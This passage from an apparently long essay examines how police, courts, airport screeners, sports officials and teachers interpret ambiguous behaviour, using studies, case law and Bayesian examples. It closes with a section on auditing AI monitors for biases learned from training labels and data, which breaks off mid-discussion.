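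It seems officers could already tell which of their suspicions were weak, and had been acting on them anyway. The order gave them no new information about pedestrians, so it probably raised their threshold for stopping someone without improving their ability to tell who was armed. One of the six officers Mummolo interviewed remembered thinking, "They're really watching us now." Others said they became more cautious because they feared punishment.

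Officers could also have raised the recorded hit rate by describing failed weapon stops as stops for other suspected crimes, but Mummolo found that those stops did not increase. The possibility that officers kept making weak stops without filing a form is harder to rule out. Abrams and Goonetilleke cite a later audit of body-camera footage, which estimated that New York's records missed about 40% of stops. Mummolo considers false reporting a very unlikely explanation for the sudden change. The six officers' accounts support him, but six is too few to represent a force of more than 30,000.

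The order did not remove the racial gap in hit rates, and some evidence suggests that the improvement was greater in whiter neighbourhoods. This makes sense if the order raised everyone's threshold without changing how officers interpreted what they saw. Homicides did not jump after the order. Police found fewer weapons in later years, but a new mayor, a new commissioner and the court's ruling could all have contributed.

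Other cities show a similar pattern over a longer period. In the cities that Abrams and Goonetilleke studied, the average rate of pedestrian frisks fell by almost half between 2019 and 2023, while the share of frisks that found a gun rose from 2.6% to 6.1%. Public criticism may have made officers more selective about whom they frisked. But more Americans also acquired guns during the pandemic, which would have raised that share even if officers chose people the same way as before.

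### Suspicious passengers

In a programme called SPOT (Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques), officers of the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) watched people in airport security queues for signs of stress, fear or deception. Each sign was worth a number of points, and a passenger with enough points faced questions and an extra search. A checklist that *The Intercept* published in 2015 included yawning, whistling, throat clearing and arriving late. Innocent passengers do all of these things, and a fear of flying or of missing a flight can produce several at once.

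The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2010 that the TSA had introduced SPOT nationwide before establishing that it had a scientific basis. About two billion passengers passed through the airports using SPOT between 2004 and 2008. Officers picked out roughly 152,000 for extra screening, and police arrested 1,083 of them, or 0.7%. The arrests were mostly on grounds such as immigration offences, outstanding warrants and false documents, which the programme was not set up to find.

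Terrorists are so rare among air passengers that picking them out by their behaviour is extremely hard. The auditors found that 16 people later linked to terrorist plots had passed through SPOT airports at least 23 times, which is about one journey in 90 million. Even if a terrorist were a hundred times as likely as anyone else to show some combination of signs, a passenger who showed it would have only about a one in a million chance of being a terrorist. The same problem arises in any search for a rare crime, including searches by software that flags drivers for unusual routes.

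In 2013 the auditors recommended that the TSA limit further spending on the programme, which had cost about $900 million since 2007. They cited reviews of more than 400 studies, which showed, as the experiments on detectives had, that behaviour is a poor guide to lying. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees the TSA, objected that its officers also looked for stress and fear. But 21 of the 25 officers the auditors interviewed said that some of the signs were subjective. Officers' referrals ranged from none to 26 passengers per 160 hours of work.

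The TSA later cut its list to 36 signs and gave the auditors 178 sources to support them. In 2017 the auditors concluded that only three of those sources contained valid evidence for the signs they were cited for, and that 28 of the signs had no valid evidence. Many of the sources were news reports or opinion pieces. Some of the 28 signs may still be useful, but the TSA had no good way of knowing which.

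The best evidence in favour of SPOT came from a comparison that the Department of Homeland Security published in 2011. Screeners checked two groups of passengers, those whom officers had found suspicious and a large number chosen at random. They were about nine times as likely to find a high-risk passenger, such as someone with false documents, in the first group. Because the comparison included a random group, which police records lack, it could show what officers miss when they rely on suspicion. But the screeners knew why each passenger had been chosen and may have searched the first group harder. A fair comparison would use screeners who did not know which group each passenger was in. Airports could arrange this fairly easily, because every passenger already goes through security.

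## How courts read innocent conduct

Most police stops never come before a judge. A judge typically reviews a stop only if officers found a gun or drugs, prosecutors brought charges, and the defendant asked the court to exclude the evidence, arguing that the officers had no lawful reason for the stop. The judge then decides whether an ambiguous act was suspicious enough to justify the stop, and often explains the decision in a written opinion. The opinion shows which facts the judge thought important and how the judge described them. When judges on the same panel disagree, readers can compare two accounts of the same evidence.

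Judicial opinions are poor evidence of how often judges or police make mistakes. If officers find a weapon in 3% of 1,000 stops, judges may hear about some of the 30 successful stops but hardly ever about the other 970. Scholars then discuss only some of the resulting opinions. Judges also write opinions to justify a decision, and may leave out what persuaded them. Appeals courts often have to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the side that won in the lower court, so a one-sided description may reflect that rule rather than the judge's expectations.

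Judges who know that the police found a gun might also think the stop more reasonable than it was, though some evidence suggests otherwise. In 2011 the law professor Jeffrey Rachlinski and two colleagues reported experiments in which more than 900 judges assessed whether the police had good enough grounds for a search. Judges who knew what the search had found ruled much like those who didn't.

### Adding up innocent acts

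The US Supreme Court created the rule for brief police stops in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). A Cleveland detective, Martin McFadden, noticed two men on a street corner who he said "didn't look right to me". He watched for ten to twelve minutes as they took turns walking past a shop, looking in the window and then conferring, and he concluded that they were planning a robbery. The Court accepted that standing on a corner or looking in shop windows is not unusual, but these men had looked in the same window about 24 times. It held that an officer may stop someone based on specific facts and rational inferences from them, but not on a hunch.

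In *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), drug agents stopped a man at Honolulu airport. He had paid $2,100 in cash for tickets, flown to Miami for only 48 hours, checked no luggage and looked nervous. The Court said each fact was consistent with innocent travel but that together they justified the stop. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, pointed out that agents in other cases had treated passengers as suspicious for leaving the plane first, last or in the middle.

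In *United States v. Arvizu* (2002), a border agent in Arizona stopped a minivan partly because the driver slowed down without looking at him and the children in the back waved oddly. A lower court considered the facts one by one and gave most of them no weight. The Supreme Court rejected this as a "divide-and-conquer" analysis.

The Court was right that weak clues can add up. If four independent facts are each 1.5 times as likely when a person is guilty as when the person is innocent, together they multiply the odds of guilt by about five. But four facts that are equally likely in both cases leave the odds unchanged. The law professor Aliza Hochman Bloom, in *Whack-A-Mole Reasonable Suspicion* (2024), quotes a Massachusetts judge who compared eight innocuous observations to eight zeros. Clues can also overlap. Trembling hands and a lack of eye contact may both be signs of the same nervousness,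 and South Carolina's highest court complained in 2016 that police were turning nervousness into many separate elements.

One fact can also change what another means, as in the Supreme Court's *District of Columbia v. R. W.* (2026). An officer answered a call about a suspicious vehicle at about two in the morning. As he pulled up, two people ran from a car, and the driver began to back up with a rear door still open. The local appeals court disregarded the call and the running, and found the rest too weak to justify a stop. The Supreme Court reversed. Backing out of a parking space means little in itself, but few innocent drivers would do it without checking the doors when their passengers had just fled.

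Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting, replied that judges must weigh facts one at a time to explain their reasoning. She also defended giving the call no weight, because an officer cannot get reasonable suspicion from a colleague's unsupported hunch. This sensibly guards against double counting, since the word "suspicious" in a radio message is only a label.

### Places and gestures

In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), a man in a Chicago neighbourhood known for drug dealing looked towards a line of four police cars and ran. The Supreme Court held that being in a high-crime area is not enough to justify a stop, but that officers may take the area into account, and that running away without provocation there was enough. Justice John Paul Stevens doubted that the evidence showed the man was running from the police, because it was unclear whether he could have recognised their cars.

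In *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), the trial judge, Shira Scheindlin, ruled that the city's stop-and-frisk programme was unconstitutional. Two officers had explained to her what they meant by "furtive movements". One officer's list included changing direction, looking over a shoulder, going in and out of a pocket, and stuttering. The other described people sitting on benches outside a building who made a quick movement, such as bending down and standing up again. Stops were 18% more likely to lead to an arrest if the officer had not ticked the "furtive movements" box. Looking over one's shoulder does not make a person less likely to be guilty, so officers probably used this box, like the "high crime area" one, to justify weak stops.

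### Reasons to trust the officer

Judges have some good reasons to defer to the police. An officer who has worked on a street for years may recognise a drug sale that a judge would miss, and the Supreme Court tells judges to allow for that experience. In *Wardlow* the Court also said that officers may detain people to resolve an ambiguity, and accepted that some of those people would be innocent. In the case of the parked Cadillac in Jackson, Mississippi, Jones added that law-abiding people in dangerous neighbourhoods "desperately need protection", and that Jackson's murder rate was among the highest in the country.

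How far judges should defer to police officers depends on whether experience makes officers more accurate. In Meissner and Kassin's experiment, experienced investigators were no better at detecting lies than less experienced ones. Bloom cites a study in which police officers were no better than students at telling from videos who was carrying a hidden gun. Even so, when the New York officers had to write out their reasons, the stops they gave up were mostly the ones they should have given up. Judges therefore have better grounds for trusting an officer who describes a particular object or movement than one who says only that someone looked wrong.

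### Ten to fifteen seconds in Jackson

Officer Eric Stanton watched the two men in the Cadillac. He testified that they "didn't appear to be exiting the vehicle" or using the shop, so he decided to conduct what he called a "field interview". He reported no suspicious movement, and nobody had called the police about the men.

Jones relied on four things: recent crime in the area, Stanton's training and ten years of experience, where the car was parked, and the men's failure to get out. She and Judge Elrod described the same scene very differently:

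| Evidence | Jones, for the majority | Elrod, dissenting |
|---|---|---|
| It was 8:30 on a Saturday evening, and dark | "at night" | "early evening" |
| The men stayed in the car for 10 to 15 seconds | They were "dawdling" | They "just sat there" |
| The car faced a brick wall in a small car park | It was as far as possible from the storefront | It was in one of only five or six spaces |
| The shop was open | Such shops are frequent targets for robbers | People go there for soft drinks, batteries and gum |

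"Dawdling" implies that the men took longer than they should have, but ten to fifteen seconds is barely long enough to turn off an engine, undo a seat belt and find a wallet. McFadden watched his two men for about fifty times as long.

The majority's account of the parking space is harder to defend. Jones wrote that the car was as far as possible from the storefront, and later that it was "suspiciously close" to the shop. Both can be true in a small car park, but if parking far away suggests hiding and parking close suggests watching, nowhere the men parked could have made them look less suspicious. The roulette player who became more confident in red whatever the ball did made the same mistake.

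According to Keene, Stanton never testified that the choice of space was suspicious. If so, the judges drew that inference themselves, and deference to an officer's experience cannot support it. When the defence asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling, the government's lawyers, Prelogar, Polite and Noll, described the Cadillac in *Brief for the United States in Opposition* as the "lone car" there at night. The Court declined to hear the case.

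An example with invented numbers shows how much stronger McFadden's evidence was. Suppose that one pair of men in 500 outside a shop is planning a robbery, and that robbers are 200 times as likely as other people to look in the same window 24 times, but only twice as likely to stay in a parked car for fifteen seconds. The chance that the men are robbers is then about 29% if they keep looking in the window and 0.4% if they stay in the car. For the men in the car to be as suspicious as the men at the window, about one pair in six outside the shop would have to be planning a robbery. A high crime rate makes robbery more likely for everyone who parks there, but it doesn't bring the share of robbers close to one in six.

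Elrod also cited earlier cases in which the same appeals court had found too little suspicion. In one from 2020, police stopped a man outside a petrol station where there had been several recent drive-by shootings. He was wearing a jacket on a hot night and shorts in a local gang's colour, and a woman with him had walked away when the officers arrived. Jones discounted that case because the trial judge had not held a hearing on the evidence. In another, from 1979, the court said that a stop of two men in a parked car might have been lawful if the officer had watched them longer and seen them do something suspicious. Stanton could also have kept watching, which would have been a much milder way to resolve the ambiguity than surrounding the car.

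### How an inference becomes a fact

Keene argues that judges often put an inference into their description of what happened and then treat the description as evidence. In *Terry*, the Supreme Court first described the men as "strolling", then as "pacing" when it explained why they were suspicious. In a 2023 case in Washington, D.C., one man handed another a backpack and received an object that the watching officer could not identify. Judges called this a "hand-to-hand" exchange, a phrase that suggests drug dealing. One of them wrote that handing over a bookbag in a high-crime area is quite different from doing so in the Library of Congress. Judge Robert Wilkins, dissenting, objected that this reasoning would make people in such areas look suspicious whenever they handed over anything in an opaque bag.

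Both judges had a point. A bag that changes hands where people often sell drugs is more likely to contain drugs, so the location is relevant. But it should count only once. A judge counts it twice by calling the exchange a drug-style "transaction" because of where it happened, and then citing both the transaction and the location as grounds for suspicion.

Keene bases five steps for judges on Elrod's dissent:

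1. Identify what the officer testified to seeing.
2. Separate those facts from any interpretation that the officer or the court has added.
3. Check whether evidence supports the interpretation, and describe the behaviour plainly.
4. Ask whether the plain description gives a rational basis for the inference.
5. Do not rest the inference merely on the area's crime rate.

In the Jackson case, the facts that remain after these steps are that two men sat briefly in a car outside an open shop, in an area with recent crime. Most of the suspicion then comes from the area, which is not enough under *Wardlow*. Keene would prefer courts to stop considering high-crime areas altogether, though she thinks that is unlikely. Part of her reason is Grunwald and Fagan's finding that officers' use of the label is more closely related to residents' race than to crime.

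Keene's evidence that racial stereotypes produced the judges' wording is weaker. She relies on laboratory work such as Duncan's shove experiment, and we can't tell from the opinions what the same judges would have written about a white defendant. In one study she cites, white judges showed no preference for white or Black defendants when race was explicit, although a test of automatic associations suggested that they favoured white people. She takes this as a sign that judges can correct for bias once they are alert to it.

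One of Keene's examples also weakens her argument. In 2012 a court upheld the stop of a man who had been reclining in his car outside an open restaurant at 1:15 in the morning. Keene says the court overlooked his explanation that a friend had gone in to see about a table, but he gave it after the police had blocked his car. A good explanation given after a stop cannot discredit it, just as a gun found afterwards cannot justify it. Her five steps are still useful, because a judge can follow them without deciding whether anybody was prejudiced.

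### A word with three meanings

Bloom examined five years of state and federal cases in which police justified a stop or search by saying that someone had been "blading". She found that some officers used the word to mean turning the body to present a thinner profile or move away, some to mean hiding a gun, and some to mean taking a fighting stance. An Alaska officer said it might mean either hiding something or preparing to fight. In North Carolina, a driver "bladed" when he leaned across to get his documents during a traffic stop.

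A Wisconsin court pointed out that nobody can walk away from someone without turning, and said that calling this "blading" gave it a "false patina of objectivity". In a Washington, D.C., case, a judge who watched the body-camera video thought the man's position was consistent with crossing the street diagonally. In 2023 Massachusetts's highest court upheld a search of a girl who had kept looking back at officers and adjusting her waistband as she walked away. But it told judges to have witnesses describe what they saw in as much detail as possible instead of calling it "blading".

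Bloom uses "whack-a-mole" to describe how police adopt a new vague phrase when courts grow sceptical of an old one, such as "furtive movements". The contradictory definitions are well documented, but this shift is less certain. Her belief that "furtive movements" has become less common is based on reading hundreds of cases, and she says that someone should count them. She also found that police used "blading" almost exclusively about people of colour. We can't tell whether they chose the word because of race or mostly stopped people of colour without knowing who else they stopped in similar circumstances.

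She suggests that officers state their top three reasons on their body cameras before they approach someone. This would stop officers from adding reasons after finding a gun, though it would not make the original reasons any better.

### Innocent reasons to run

In *Commonwealth v. Warren* (2016), Massachusetts's highest court considered the case of a Black man who had run from Boston police investigating a burglary. A report by the city's police department had concluded that Black men were more likely to have repeated encounters with police. The court reasoned that an innocent man might run to avoid the "recurring indignity of being racially profiled", and held that flight in these circumstances deserves little, if any, weight. In 2020 it extended this reasoning to nervous and evasive behaviour. Maryland's highest court agreed in 2022 that young Black men may have innocent reasons to run,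 but still upheld the stop in that case.

In *Wardlow*, the Court treated a high-crime area as a reason to take flight more seriously, but such an area can also make flight weaker evidence, just as it made nervousness weaker evidence for Officers Adams and Baker. In a hypothetical quiet district, 1% of pedestrians are carrying drugs. 40% of them run when they see the police, and so do 2% of innocent people. Someone who runs there has about a 17% chance of carrying drugs. In a heavily policed district, 2% of pedestrians carry drugs and 40% of them still run, but so do 20% of innocent people, because they expect trouble. A runner there has only about a 4% chance of carrying drugs, although carrying drugs is twice as common. Keene cites a study, available when the Court decided *Wardlow*, in which only one in 26 stops based on flight led to an arrest.

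In this example, guilty people in the second district are still twice as likely to run as innocent ones. Giving flight no weight would discard evidence, so "little" weight is easier to justify than none. To know how much weight is right, courts would need local figures on who runs and what officers find.

### Why trials favour the innocent reading

At trial, the rule for ambiguous evidence is almost the reverse. California has a standard jury instruction on circumstantial evidence, from which jurors must infer what happened. Under it, jurors who can reasonably draw two conclusions from the evidence, one pointing to guilt and the other to innocence, must accept the one that points to innocence, though they must reject any unreasonable explanation. Federal courts don't require such an instruction. In *Holland v. United States* (1954), the Supreme Court held that properly explaining reasonable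 doubt is enough. The two approaches should usually lead to the same verdict, since a juror who finds an innocent explanation reasonable will normally have a reasonable doubt.

The Supreme Court repeated in *R. W.* that officers need not rule out innocent conduct before they stop someone. The lower court had suggested that the driver might not have noticed the open door. That possibility did not make the stop unlawful, but if a California prosecution depended on the open door, jurors who found that explanation reasonable would have to accept it.

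The main reason for the difference is the cost of a mistake. Acting on a suspicion makes sense if

chance of guilt × harm of missing a guilty person > chance of innocence × harm of acting against an innocent one

An old legal maxim holds that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, jurors should convict only when the chance of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. If failing to stop a robber is nine times as bad as briefly stopping an innocent person, an officer should make the stop whenever the chance that the person is a robber is above 10%. Courts have avoided putting an exact figure on reasonable suspicion, but in 2020 the Supreme Court said that it falls considerably short of 51%.

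An officer can also learn more from a stop and let the person go a few minutes later, while a guilty verdict may put someone in prison for years. This argument for a low threshold is weaker if the stop is harsh or officers stop many people. In *Terry* the Court accepted that even a brief pat-down can be frightening and humiliating. Otha Ray Flowers, the man in the driver's seat in Jackson, had five or six patrol cars around him before anyone asked him a question.

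The jury that convicted Flowers decided only whether he had illegally possessed a gun. Judges alone ruled on what he had been doing in the car, and they had to find only reasonable suspicion. If prosecutors had charged him with planning a robbery because he sat there for fifteen seconds, jurors following California's instruction would have had to accept that he might have been finishing a conversation.

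## Reputation effects in sport and schools

In baseball, cameras record where every pitch went, so researchers can check an umpire's ruling against the right answer. No such check was possible on whether the men in the Cadillac were casing the shop. Other sports also lack an objective record of the right answer, but their referees make thousands of recorded rulings on ambiguous acts. Schools keep records too, and the same adults judge the same child repeatedly, which gives a reputation time to form.

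Records from sport can still mislead if they cover only some of the rulings, as records of police stops do. US Major League Baseball first let players challenge an umpire's call in 2026, and the tracking system overturned 5,686 of 10,557 challenged calls, according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. That 54% is not the error rate for all calls, because players challenged about four calls a game and chose ones they thought were wrong.

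### A team known for fouling

In 2002 the sport psychologist Marc Jones and two colleagues showed 38 football referees the same 50 clips of a team in blue. Five experienced referees had already sorted the clips into clear fouls, doubtful incidents and harmless ones. The researchers told some of the 38, in writing, that the blue team had a reputation for foul and aggressive play. These referees made about as many decisions as the others but gave the blue team significantly more yellow and red cards.

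The extra cards came in the clear fouls, not in the doubtful incidents where one would expect a reputation to matter most. The reputation seems to have changed how severely referees punished a foul, not whether they saw one. A clear foul can still be ambiguous, because a card often depends on whether the player was clumsy or reckless. If a team does foul recklessly more often than others, its reputation is some evidence that a given foul was reckless. But the written warning may also have hinted at what the researchers were looking for.

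### Black uniforms

The colour of a shirt is a much weaker reason to expect aggression than a record of fouls. Frank and Gilovich (1988), in *The Dark Side of Self- and Social Perception*, examined penalties in the top North American leagues for American football and ice hockey. From 1970 to 1986, the five football teams in black uniforms averaged about half a standard deviation more penalty yards than the league as a whole. When the Pittsburgh Penguins, a hockey team, changed from blue to black mid-season, their penalties rose from 8 minutes a game to 12, with the same players and coaches.

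Players in black may have been rougher, or referees may have judged them more harshly. To separate these explanations, Frank and Gilovich filmed two borderline tackles twice, with the defending team in black and then in white. They showed the films to 20 referees and 40 students, who rated how likely they would be to penalise the defenders on a nine-point scale. Some students saw the films with the colour turned down, so that both uniforms looked grey:

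| | First tackle: black | First tackle: white | Second tackle: black | Second tackle: white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referees, in colour | 7.2 | 5.3 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Students, in colour | 6.2 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Students, colour removed | 2.6 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The grey versions address an objection to Duncan's shoving experiment, that one actor may have pushed harder than another. Here the "white" version of the first tackle was, if anything, rougher, yet viewers who could see the colours judged the black version more harshly. However, the referees' statistics imply a gap of roughly 1.1 standard deviations, which is large for an effect of shirt colour and is based on very few people. A further experiment suggested that wearing black also made people readier to choose aggressive games, so black shirts may affect both how players behave and how others judge them.

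In the two latest seasons of the league records, the teams known for wearing black drew no more penalties when they wore it than when they wore their white kit, which does not fit well with an effect of shirt colour alone. Frank and Gilovich argue that a team's image carries over from one game to the next. If so, referees or players were responding more to the team's reputation than to the colour it wore that day.

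Later tests gave mixed results. In 2011 David Caldwell and Jerry Burger found no sign in professional hockey that black or red jerseys led to more penalties. A year later Gregory Webster and his colleagues used a 2003 change in the league's rules, which had teams wear their coloured jerseys at home instead of away, to separate the effect of the jersey from that of the home crowd. WGBH's *power display teams in black draw more penalties* (2012) reports that they found more penalties for darker jerseys, and more for black than for other dark colours. Dark shirts may stand out against the ice, but that would not explain why black drew more penalties than other dark colours. In football, *The impact of uniform color on judging tackles in association football* describes an experiment with 52 filmed tackles in which one team's shirts were blue, green, red or yellow. Colour had no overall effect.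 Red and blue differed only in a narrower analysis, among viewers who knew the rules well and for tackles from behind, and a result found that way could easily be due to chance.

### Umpires and star players

In baseball, if the batter does not swing, the umpire must decide whether the pitch passed through the strike zone, an imaginary box above home plate. A pitch through the box is a strike, which helps the pitcher. Kim and King (2014), in *Seeing Stars*, compared umpires' rulings with camera measurements for 756,848 pitches from 2008 and 2009. Umpires were wrong 14.66% of the time. Kim and King then asked whether the mistakes favoured pitchers of high standing, which they measured by how often a pitcher had been chosen for the annual All-Star Game:

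| | Never an All-Star | Five times an All-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch missed the zone, but the umpire called a strike | 12.8% | 14.9% |
| Pitch was in the zone, but the umpire did not call a strike | 18.9% | 17.2% |

Umpires wrongly called more strikes and fewer balls for the star, so they had a lower criterion for giving him a strike. They told balls from strikes about equally well whoever was pitching. The shift in criterion was small, at less than a tenth of a standard deviation by the usual signal detection formula, compared with between a tenth and a fifth for race in the shooter task.

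The wrong strikes this leaning adds outnumber the missed strikes it prevents, because about two thirds of the pitches umpires rule on miss the zone. If a five-time All-Star throws the usual mix of pitches, his status causes about eight additional mistakes per 1,000 rulings. These figures do not support defending the leaning as sound inference, even though good pitchers hit the zone more often and pitches near the edge are hard to see.

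Stars known for precise control gained most, and stars who often missed the zone gained little or nothing. Umpires therefore seem to have responded to an expectation about where the ball would go, and not just to fame. For pitches in the zone, status mattered more near the edge than in the middle, where umpires hardly ever made a mistake. Kim and King expected the same pattern for pitches outside the zone but did not find it.

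The baseball analyst Phil Birnbaum writes in *Are umpires biased in favor of star pitchers?* (2015) that Kim and King's study does not support their conclusion "in any meaningful way". One possible problem is that precise pitchers differ from others in more than status. When a pitch arrives where the catcher is holding his glove, the glove stays still and the pitch looks like a strike. Kim and King allowed for each pitch's distance from the zone and each catcher's general skill, but not for how the glove moved on each pitch.

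Korean baseball offers a cleaner test because its top league gave all ball-and-strike calls to a machine in 2024. *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?* (Cho and Lee, 2026) compares pitches that crossed at nearly the same point within 5.5 centimetres of the edge of the strike zone. Human umpires had called 1.5 percentage points fewer strikes against star batters than against others. Under the machine, the gap shrank to between 0.2 and 0.4 points. The estimate is somewhat fragile, since it loses statistical significance when the comparison uses slightly wider areas. Even if it is accurate, the favour was worth only about one run per star in a season. The count affected umpires more than reputation did. They were 6.1 points more likely to call a strike when the batter was ahead in the count, and 6.7 points less likely when one more strike would put him out.

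### The second offence

Teachers cannot check their judgements against video footage, so researchers have had to study how they judge the same misbehaviour. In *Two Strikes*, Okonofua and Eberhardt (2015) gave American schoolteachers the disciplinary record of an invented pupil with two minor offences, insubordination and disturbing the class. Some records carried a stereotypically Black name (Darnell or Deshawn) and others a stereotypically white one (Greg or Jake). The first experiment included 53 teachers and the second 191, according to Education Week (2015).

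Teachers reacted much the same to both pupils after the first offence. Pacific Standard's *Going to the Principal’s Office, in Black or White* reports that after the second, they were about 25% more troubled by the Black pupil's behaviour. In the second experiment, teachers were also more likely to see his two offences as part of a pattern and to imagine suspending him one day. In 2020, Okonofua and Shoshana Jarvis reported a similar bias among school principals and their deputies, who often decide whether to suspend a pupil.

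The growing gap looks like double counting, but Bayes' rule can produce one too. Suppose a teacher believes that 2% of white pupils and 4% of Black pupils are persistent troublemakers, and that each offence is five times as likely from a troublemaker as from anyone else:

| | White pupil | Black pupil |
|---|---|---|
| Before any offence | 2% | 4% |
| After one offence | 9% | 17% |
| After two offences | 34% | 51% |

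The gap widens from 2 points to 17, although the teacher interprets each offence the same way for both pupils. (Hannah's test in the Darley and Gross experiment was different, because her answers suggested both high and low ability.) If the starting belief is false, the teacher is being unfair to the Black pupil, but the error is in that belief rather than in how the teacher handles the evidence. The 2-point gap at the first offence would also be hard to detect in an experiment with 53 people.

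A larger experiment suggests that teachers do judge the same act differently depending on a pupil's race. In 2022 the sociologist Jayanti Owens reported showing 1,339 teachers from 295 US schools a video of a white, Black or Latino boy committing the same routine classroom misbehaviour. Teachers blamed the Black and Latino boys more and were more willing to refer them for discipline. Teachers in schools with many minority pupils also blamed boys of every race more than teachers in mostly white schools did. This second result resembles the effect of a "high crime area" on police, but it is less certain than the first because Owens could not randomly assign teachers to schools. Teachers who are quick to blame may be more likely to work in schools with many minority pupils, or teachers may learn to expect trouble there.

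### Asking teachers to look for other explanations

If teachers expect misbehaviour to come from bad character, reminding them of other causes might help. In 2016 Okonofua, David Paunesku and Gregory Walton tested this with 31 mathematics teachers and 1,682 pupils at five California middle schools. Some teachers did a short online exercise about why adolescents misbehave and how to keep their trust while disciplining them. The rest did an exercise about technology in teaching. Over the year, schools suspended 4.8% of pupils whose teachers did the misbehaviour exercise and 9.6% of pupils whose teachers did the technology one.

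Halving suspensions with about an hour of reading and writing is a remarkable result, but the researchers randomised 31 teachers rather than the 1,682 pupils, so a few unusually strict teachers in one group could account for a good part of the difference. In a larger trial in 2022, with 66 teachers and 5,822 pupils, suspensions fell mainly among Black and Hispanic pupils. The racial gap in suspension rates was 5.9 percentage points among pupils of the trained teachers, compared with 10.6 among the others. This is better evidence because the researchers had registered their analysis in advance, though 66 teachers is still a modest number and some of the same researchers ran both trials.

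Neither trial shows that teachers became better at judging what a pupil had done. Teachers may have become less quick to punish, or pupils who felt respected may have behaved better. In the second trial, the benefit lasted into the next school year, when the pupils had different teachers. Better behaviour would explain that, as would a cleaner record, which gives the next teacher less reason to expect trouble.

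### When honest people avoid looking guilty

People who know that an observer is judging them can change what the observer sees. Baseball catchers practise "framing", or catching a borderline pitch so that it looks like a strike. In Korea, a catcher one standard deviation better than average at framing saved his team about 4.5 runs a season, several times what star batters gained from umpires' favour. Once a machine called the pitches, the skill became worthless. Pitchers also exploited their reputations. Kim and King quote the former pitcher Bob Gibson as saying that when umpires gave Greg Maddux a strike just outside the zone, he would throw to the same spot again or try half an inch further out.

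Honest people may also avoid doing the right thing because it looks bad. The economists Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki showed how far this can go in *Bad Reputation* (2003). In their model, a car is equally likely to need a new engine or a tune-up, and only the mechanic can tell which. An honest mechanic wants to do the right repair, while a crooked one always replaces the engine. Each new customer knows which repairs the mechanic has done before, but not whether the cars needed them.

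Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to the customer and the wrong one costs 2. A crook is right half the time, so a customer who hires one loses 0.5 on average. If customers expect mechanics who aren't crooks to work honestly, they will therefore hire a mechanic as long as the chance that he is a crook is at most two thirds. Each engine replacement doubles the odds that he is a crook, because crooks replace every engine and honest mechanics replace half.

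Suppose customers think an honest mechanic is 60% likely to be a crook, and one brings him a car that needs a new engine. Replacing the engine would raise their suspicion to 75%, and he would never get another customer. A tune-up would prove him honest, since crooks never do one. If he cares enough about future business, he does the tune-up and leaves the customer with an engine that still needs replacing.

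Customers can foresee this. If an honest mechanic in that position does nothing but tune-ups, he too is right only half the time, so nobody should hire a mechanic at 60% suspicion. The highest suspicion at which he can replace an engine and stay in business is now 50%. But that creates the same problem for a mechanic at 40%, because one replacement would raise suspicion of him to 57%. The limit falls to a third, then a fifth, then a ninth. Ely and Välimäki prove that as an honest mechanic cares increasingly about the future, his gains from the business shrink towards nothing, even if customers began with only a slight suspicion. They also show that returning customers can prevent this loss, because they have a reason to give the mechanic time to prove himself.

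The mechanic's efforts to look honest also deprive customers of information. When he did whatever each car needed, an owner whose car got a tune-up could infer that the engine was sound. Once he does tune-ups regardless, the owner learns nothing about the car from getting one. Something similar can happen to a boy with a reputation for fighting. If he avoids every quarrel, including those he could have calmed, his teacher sees the same behaviour whether he is kind or vicious. That behaviour has a likelihood ratio of one, so a well-meaning boy loses his best chance to correct the teacher's opinion.

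### Reputations that contain old suspicions

A reputation is informative when it rests on accurately recorded acts. Camera measurements of where a pitcher's throws crossed the plate last season, for example, are good evidence of his control. Kim and King instead measured reputation by how often a pitcher had walked batters (let them reach base by missing the strike zone four times), which depends partly on umpires' calls. A pitcher whose doubtful pitches are called strikes walks fewer batters. This improves his reputation for control, and that may lead umpires to call more of his doubtful pitches strikes. Part of his reputation then comes from earlier favourable calls, and an umpire who relies on all of it counts those calls a second time, as evidence of control.

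School records can also reflect what the observer expected, and there is no video to check them against. Suppose that two boys each do ten borderline things in a term. Their teacher expects trouble from one of them and reports six of his acts, but only three of the other's. The next teacher reads the two files and concludes that the first boy misbehaves twice as often. Her conclusion is reasonable if she doesn't know how her colleague chose what to report, but if it leads her to watch the first boy more closely, his file will keep growing faster. The number of reports cannot show her that the boys behaved alike. If each report described what the boy did, she could compare the six incidents with the three, without seeing the names, and judge whether the first boy's were any worse. She would still not know about the other boy's seven unreported acts.

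## Audits of AI models that judge actions

An audit is a systematic check of how an AI model judges cases that researchers have chosen. In one form of audit, researchers give a model the same incident in two separate conversations, changing only the name. The model has no memory of the first conversation when it answers in the second, so it can come close to judging the incident afresh, which a teacher who has read the name on a pupil's file cannot do. These tests can therefore find a label effect within a single judge, whereas Duncan needed different viewers for each version of the shove.

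### How a human expectation reaches a model

Human expectations can influence an automated monitor through biased labels in its training data, associations in the text and images it learned from, or details supplied with the case.

Developers train many monitors on cases that people have already judged. If a school trained one on the uneven reports of the teacher who expected trouble from one of two boys, the monitor would learn her expectation, and it would look accurate when the school tested it on more of her reports. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, mention research showing that posts on the neighbourhood app for Amazon's Ring doorbell cameras disproportionately portray people of colour as suspicious. A model trained on those posts would likewise learn the neighbours' suspicions along with the facts. To audit the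 effect of labels, a developer could train the same model twice, once on the original labels and once on labels from people who did not know whom they were judging, and then have both versions judge the same acts. Outsiders can rarely do this because they do not control the training.

A model can also pick up associations from ordinary text and pictures, without anyone labelling an act suspicious. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, showed five models pictures of familiar things with one detail altered, such as a chicken with three legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. They answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones they averaged 17%, and about three quarters of their answers gave the usual number. For birds with an extra leg, they were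 right 1% of the time.

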